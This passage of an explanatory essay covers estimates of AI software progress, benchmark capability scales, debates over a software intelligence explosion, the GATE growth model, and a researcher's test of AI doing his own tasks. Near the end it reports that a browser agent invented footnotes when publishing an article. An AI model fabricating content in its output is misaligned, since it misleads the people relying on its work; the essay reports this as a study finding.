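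A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that the 2024 dataset includes models of different sizes from the same period, so the fit should separate the effects of size and date. That works if one scaling law suits every model, which the preferred formula assumes by giving LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. If transformers gain more from size than LSTMs do, large transformers will perform better than the formula predicts. Since most large models are recent, the fit can then count the benefit of size as progress over time.

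### How much came from better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress came from data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages and now use carefully selected text and synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Ho finds the argument about synthetic data and distillation the most convincing, because these methods can cut the training compute of the final model by a large factor. Part of that saving comes from how compute is counted, though, since estimates usually leave out the compute used by the larger model that produced the data.

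Readers have also taken Gundlach's results as support for Millidge, assuming that data must explain whatever the algorithms don't. One of Gundlach's co-authors rejected that reading, explaining that the paper measures efficiency by loss and doesn't try to explain improvements on practical tasks. Better data may help much more with those tasks than with predicting a fixed set of texts. Even so, the Wikipedia experiment cited in the 2024 paper showed that data resembling the test text can lower loss considerably.

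Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly measured how much better data and better model recipes each contributed. They took a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing losses would be misleading when the training data differ. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

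This is good evidence about small models trained on public data, but the split may be different for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful data selection helps them more than it helps large ones. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to models made very large training runs possible, which a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

Byrnes thinks both explanations are partly right. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have increased efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes other gains to longer context windows, faster code for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning training that are hard to express as efficiency. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent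 small model that matches it for $73. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and 8-fold from data. The total comes from reported costs, but the breakdown is Byrnes's guess, and he describes himself as far from an expert.

Ho also thinks that data and scale-dependent innovations both matter. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly progress would make it about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. He doubts that architectural changes could explain a gain that large. But scale alone can't explain why models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data could more easily explain this, though he isn't sure it explains enough, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

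### A common scale for benchmarks

By then Ho had led a new estimate based on what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Each benchmark is informative only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and, a few years later, strong models all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) so combined many benchmarks into one long series. Ho wrote the paper with two colleagues from Epoch and two researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

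Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The table below applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 5, using the paper's capability estimates for four real models.

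| Model | Capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 1.2) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 88% | 8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 99% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 100% | 94% |

The easier benchmark separates the two older models well but hardly separates the newer ones, while the harder benchmark does the opposite. In practice, researchers know only the scores and have to infer from them where the models and benchmarks sit on the scale. GPT-4's 88% on the easier benchmark puts it 0.4 units above that benchmark, and its 8% on the harder one puts it about 0.5 units below. The two benchmarks are therefore about 0.9 units apart, so researchers can compare a model tested only on one with a model tested only on the other.

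The real fit does this for all the scores at once, using the values that minimise the squared errors. The data contain 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which Epoch AI describes as around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Since only differences in capability affect the predictions, the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

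To separate software from compute, the team used a second formula:

C_m = k × log F_m + b

F_m is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b measures the quality of the software. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share algorithms and data. This avoids much of Whitfill's problem, since differences between labs can't affect a comparison within one family. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

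The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only four models per family. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold fall. Other methods gave similarly varied estimates.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Main method, models with the best software | 9× | 3× to 40× |
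| k estimated from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10× | 2× to 400× |

These estimates make rapid progress more plausible because they don't rely on perplexity. But they aren't fully independent of one another, and the main method still assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The team didn't have enough data to test that assumption.

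### Detecting a change of pace

The same scale could be used to detect a sudden speedup in AI progress, such as one caused by AI systems taking over AI research. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial scores in which the pace of improvement doubled at a known date. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, their method detected the change within two to three months. But it also reported a speedup in 38% of simulations that had none, so a detection would be a reason to investigate but weak evidence by itself.

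On real data, the method estimated that improvement sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below the team's threshold of two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the faster progress to reasoning models and related changes in training. One of its four measures, based on a coding benchmark that allows few attempts and no outside tools, showed no speedup.

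A trend across all labs can also hide differences between them. In a recent post in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous AI blogger points out that OpenAI's models drove the 2024 speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. This could mean that one training improvement reached the two labs at different times.

### One capability or several

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. The single number still predicts most results fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

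A single ability score works less well when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Another group of researchers therefore estimated four abilities separately: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, working through long tasks, and answering older question sets. In its summer 2026 results, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge but below experts in abstract reasoning. This approach describes models better but needs much more data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the group added assumptions about the order of human groups and model releases. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

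Epoch AI now regularly updates a version of the single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks. It also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which partly address the objection. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

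### Ho's revised rate and the new data on loss

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that software progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes post-training. An essay he led with Arden Berg in 2025 found that early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to those from a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute. However, labs publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

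The tenfold rate is therefore a judgement based on several imperfect studies. Ho believes progress is fast mainly because different methods all suggest it is. He also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests progress of two- to fivefold a year, which is within his interval but well below his central guess.

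In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

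These data avoid two problems with the 2024 estimate, since every model comes from one lab and was evaluated on the same test. They can show whether that lab's pre-training is improving faster, but not how much of the improvement came from software, because they include each model's loss and release date but not its training compute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then combined larger runs with two years of accumulated research. If so, part of the sudden improvement would reflect more compute. Better programming data could also lower loss on OpenAI's code without helping as much elsewhere.

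Pre-training loss also can't test the post-training part of Ho's estimate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures and stressed that they don't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. Such figures can therefore miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

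Conversely, OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026 without a matching break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers. To test Ho's tenfold rate, researchers would need to know the compute used in both stages of training and the finished models' capability scores.

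## From automated research to economic growth

The tenfold rate describes years in which people still did most AI research. If AI systems took over that work, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which could then improve the software again. Ho has studied this feedback loop within AI research and, with a larger team, how it might work across the whole economy. He has also tried to get AI to do parts of his own job.

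### Returns to software research

Economists often describe the production of ideas with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For software it reads

yearly growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

where A is software efficiency, I is the current amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and a value below 1 means that researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. The returns to software research are r = λ/β. In the simplest case, with λ equal to 1, doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so an r of 2 would quadruple it.

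Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. Replacing I with A turns the growth rate into θ × A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and growth speeds up as the software improves. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing much more hardware. If r is below 1, growth slows toward zero as the software improves.

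*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways to estimate r. The simplest divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is exact only when both are growing exponentially at steady rates. Linear regression can estimate λ and β separately, but it needs frequent data and an efficiency measure that never falls. Maximum likelihood adds random noise and sudden jumps to Jones's formula, then finds the constants that make the observed history most probable. Bayesian methods start with a wide range of possible constants and narrow it using the available data.

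An estimate can fall on either side of the threshold depending on the method used. For the chess program Stockfish, the team converted 255 measurements of playing strength into efficiency and used the number of tests its developers ran each day as research effort. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood estimation gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

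For each of four other fields, the team had only one overall rate of progress. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers and used the Bayesian method.

| Field | Median r | 90% interval | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
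| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only one interval excludes values below 1. With so little data, the team couldn't check whether the formula fits these fields. A count of authors also leaves out their growing use of compute for experiments, which may have caused some of the progress.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The team had 67 years of data on US productivity and researcher numbers, but the two series rose so closely together that they carried about as much information on λ and β as three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. AI research presents a similar difficulty because effort, compute and efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time.

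### The case for and against an explosion

In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that existing estimates of r for AI contain two errors that bias them in opposite directions. One error is assuming threefold software progress a year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had already criticised as too conservative. If r is calculated by simple division and the growth of research effort stays the same, replacing this rate with Ho's tenfold rate multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, so an estimate of 0.8 would become 1.7. However, Ho isn't sure that progress was this fast before the recent rise of post-training, and combining a recent rate of progress with older growth in research effort would make r too high.

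The other error is that these estimates leave out the effect of larger training runs. If much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent innovations, part of it came from adding compute, and a fixed stock of chips would not reproduce that part. The size of this correction is unknown. If larger runs accounted for half of the tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale, the two corrections would almost exactly cancel.

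Automated researchers could get around this bottleneck by finding techniques that improve unusually fast with scale, or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard to find, because human researchers would otherwise have found them already. Researchers may also need large experiments to learn which ideas work. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The bottleneck may be weaker if progress comes mainly from better data, because AI systems could perhaps build better training tasks without larger runs.

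Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before studying the question, but that compute bottlenecks aren't strong enough to rule it out. He expects automated research to speed up progress either way. He gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year, which would take five years at the rate of tenfold per year.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident that the loop could sustain itself. They expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. They also find that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which implies an r above 1. If so, they argue, AI systems could produce dramatically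 better successors within months on the same hardware.

They consider two obstacles: limited compute for experiments, and training runs that take months. They mainly reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training more efficient, so each round could take less time than the last. This addresses the shortage of experiments well but Ho's objection less well, because more efficient experiments don't provide the larger runs that a scale-dependent innovation needs. Their use of researcher numbers can also lead them to credit people with progress that came from compute, a weakness that Ho and his co-authors identified in 2024.

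In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress, from both software and compute. If software improves tenfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, three years of progress equal about five orders of magnitude, the amount to which Ho gives a 15% chance. If software improves threefold a year instead, they equal only three and a half. The two forecasts therefore differ widely, but the exact gap depends on the disputed rate of progress.

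### The loop through the whole economy

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a slower and broader loop in which AI also automates ordinary work. Epoch credits Ege Erdil with starting the project and developing its central ideas, while Ho calibrated parameters, helped refine the model and coordinated outside feedback.

In the simulation, a planner tries to maximise people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which the planner uses to train larger models or to run existing ones. Larger training runs increase the share of tasks that AI can do. Running the models supplies "digital workers" for those tasks, and their number equals the available compute divided by the compute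 needed to replace one person. More labour raises output, so the planner has more to invest the next year.

GATE's calibration uses much of Ho's earlier work. His estimate of the energy limit of chips helps set the maximum efficiency of hardware, and software research follows Jones's formula, with an r of 1.25 taken from the 2024 survey. That value applies to research labour. Extra spending is assumed to buy proportionally less extra labour, which reduces the return on spending to about 0.44. AI doesn't do the research directly in the model, so it speeds up software progress only by making the economy richer. That is one reason GATE doesn't produce the software intelligence explosion Eth and Davidson describe.

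Tasks that AI can't do hold back growth, an effect economists link to William Baumol. *GATE* combines all tasks into one labour total:

total labour = (average over all tasks of T_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of labour on task i, and ρ determines how easily one task can substitute for another. A negative ρ means that tasks complement each other, so too little labour on one task limits the value of extra labour on the others. The default is −0.65.

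Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for some share of tasks and none for the others. If ρ is negative, the automated tasks add nothing to the average, so the remaining tasks set a ceiling on the total. At 30% automation, the ceiling is 0.7^(−1/0.65), or about 1.7 times the original labour, if displaced workers can't change tasks. If they can, each remaining task has 1/0.7 times as many workers, and the ceiling rises to about 2.5 times.

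| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if workers can't move | Ceiling if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| 50% | 2.9× | 5.8× |
| 90% | 35× | 345× |

These ceilings help explain why the model predicts such fast growth long before full automation. Labour has a weight of 0.65 in output, so a 2.5-fold increase in labour raises output by about 80% even if capital stays the same, and new investment would add more. Spread over five years, an 80% increase would be growth of 12% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy in recent years.

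### What GATE predicts, and who believes it

In the default simulation, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, requires AI to automate 50–70% of tasks. The simulation also gives 23% growth in 2027 and an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure far too aggressive and extremely unlikely to come true.

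They tried to moderate the results with three additions to the model. One makes investors ignore most of the benefits that research brings to others. Another makes them uncertain how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks. With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year at 40% automation and reaches explosive growth around full automation.

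The investment result is harder to reconcile with reality. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who knows that AI will eventually do all their work has good reason to spend enormous sums to make that happen sooner. Assuming that investors ignore benefits to others barely changes the initial investment. Adding uncertainty cuts it from 24% to 15% of world output, still far more than companies invest. Potlogea and Ho suggest regulation, the cost of automating physical work and investors' caution as possible explanations, but they can't identify the main one.

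That gap also undermines the growth figure for 2027, which assumes that the world had already begun investing on this scale in 2025. The simulation is more useful for showing what would follow from its assumptions, and Epoch states in its documentation that the outputs are conditional and are not its own forecasts. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that people shouldn't be nearly certain either way about whether explosive growth will happen this century. They find confident scepticism especially hard to justify, because a fairly standard economic model produced large accelerations under most of the settings they tried.

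Reviewers disagreed about whether GATE is too aggressive or too cautious. In comments published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised its treatment of technology, particularly the distinction between hardware advances, which improve only new chips, and software advances, which improve every chip already installed. His main concern was that GATE holds ρ constant. AI that assists experienced workers today might later replace or supervise them, so the way human and machine labour fit together could change during the simulation. He also questioned the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers, arguing that it accumulates algorithms and the machines that run them.

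Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE was far too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he objected to "fatal assumptions" that effectively ignore AI systems much faster or more capable than people. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than the one he considered most likely. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but his central criticism matches the model's design, which leaves out AI systems doing research to improve AI.

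The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticised GATE from the other side in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, the model still predicted 10% growth by 2030. They argued that a model that can't produce a future without a takeoff isn't much use for judging whether one will happen. They also doubted that a single number could describe how every pair of tasks in the economy fits together. Still, they thought GATE gave economists and technologists a clearer set of assumptions to argue about.

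Golub and the podcasters both single out how tasks relate to one another, probably the most important weakness. The ceilings in the table rise steeply because every task in the model is equally replaceable. If a few tasks were much harder to do without, they could hold back the economy even after AI had automated most of the others.

### Ho's attempt to automate his own job

Researchers could check such models against reality if they knew how much work AI can do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to this. His example is OpenAI's GDPval, which contains 1,320 realistic work tasks that take experts seven hours on average. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the benchmark's release, but AI's effect on the economy remained small. Ho attributes the gap to the need for tests that evaluators can run quickly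 and often, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end over the messier ones found in real jobs.

He therefore chose three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result himself.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild GATE's interactive website | Working page, but wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
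| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to fix | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Claude Code quickly built the website, but its version of GATE predicted much slower growth than the original. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 40 comments on the article over two rounds of feedback. It added missing graphs and links but introduced new errors, and Ho decided he would rather start again. The most basic failures occurred in publishing, which Ho describes as two hours of tedious work. Claude's browser extension couldn't reliably copy the text out of Google Docs, and ChatGPT's browser agent copied it but made up the footnotes.

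Ho based his forecast for the website partly on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length was about six hours and was doubling roughly twice a year, so he expected it to reach about a day by December. He thought the website would take a person several days. For writing, he had no such trend and relied on judgement. He expected slower progress in writing because its quality is hard to score and AI companies earn more from coding.

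This was a small test in which one person chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and judged the results. Ho acknowledges that more skilled users might have got better work from the same models. But the test shows where the models failed, and he recommends that lawyers, economists and people in other fields try the same exercise.

Such tests are somewhat less rigorous, but they are cheap. Ho estimates that measuring human performance on GDPval required about $700,000 worth of experts' time, while his own three attempts took at most three hours. The effects of AI vary widely between occupations, so his results are a poor guide to jobs unlike his own.

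Ho expects to still have his job when AI can do all three tasks. He expects his work to look much the same until about 2027, and AI to take over large parts of it between then and 2029. He would then spend more time managing AI systems, working around their odd weaknesses and deciding what to study. He expects this to last "a handful more years before it's finally game over for my job." He gives no date for AI that can do all human work, and writes that nobody knows for sure.

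Ho expects a delay because automating one task often reveals another that people had overlooked. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI learned to write better questions, the hard part would become following the conversation and asking what listeners would want to know next.
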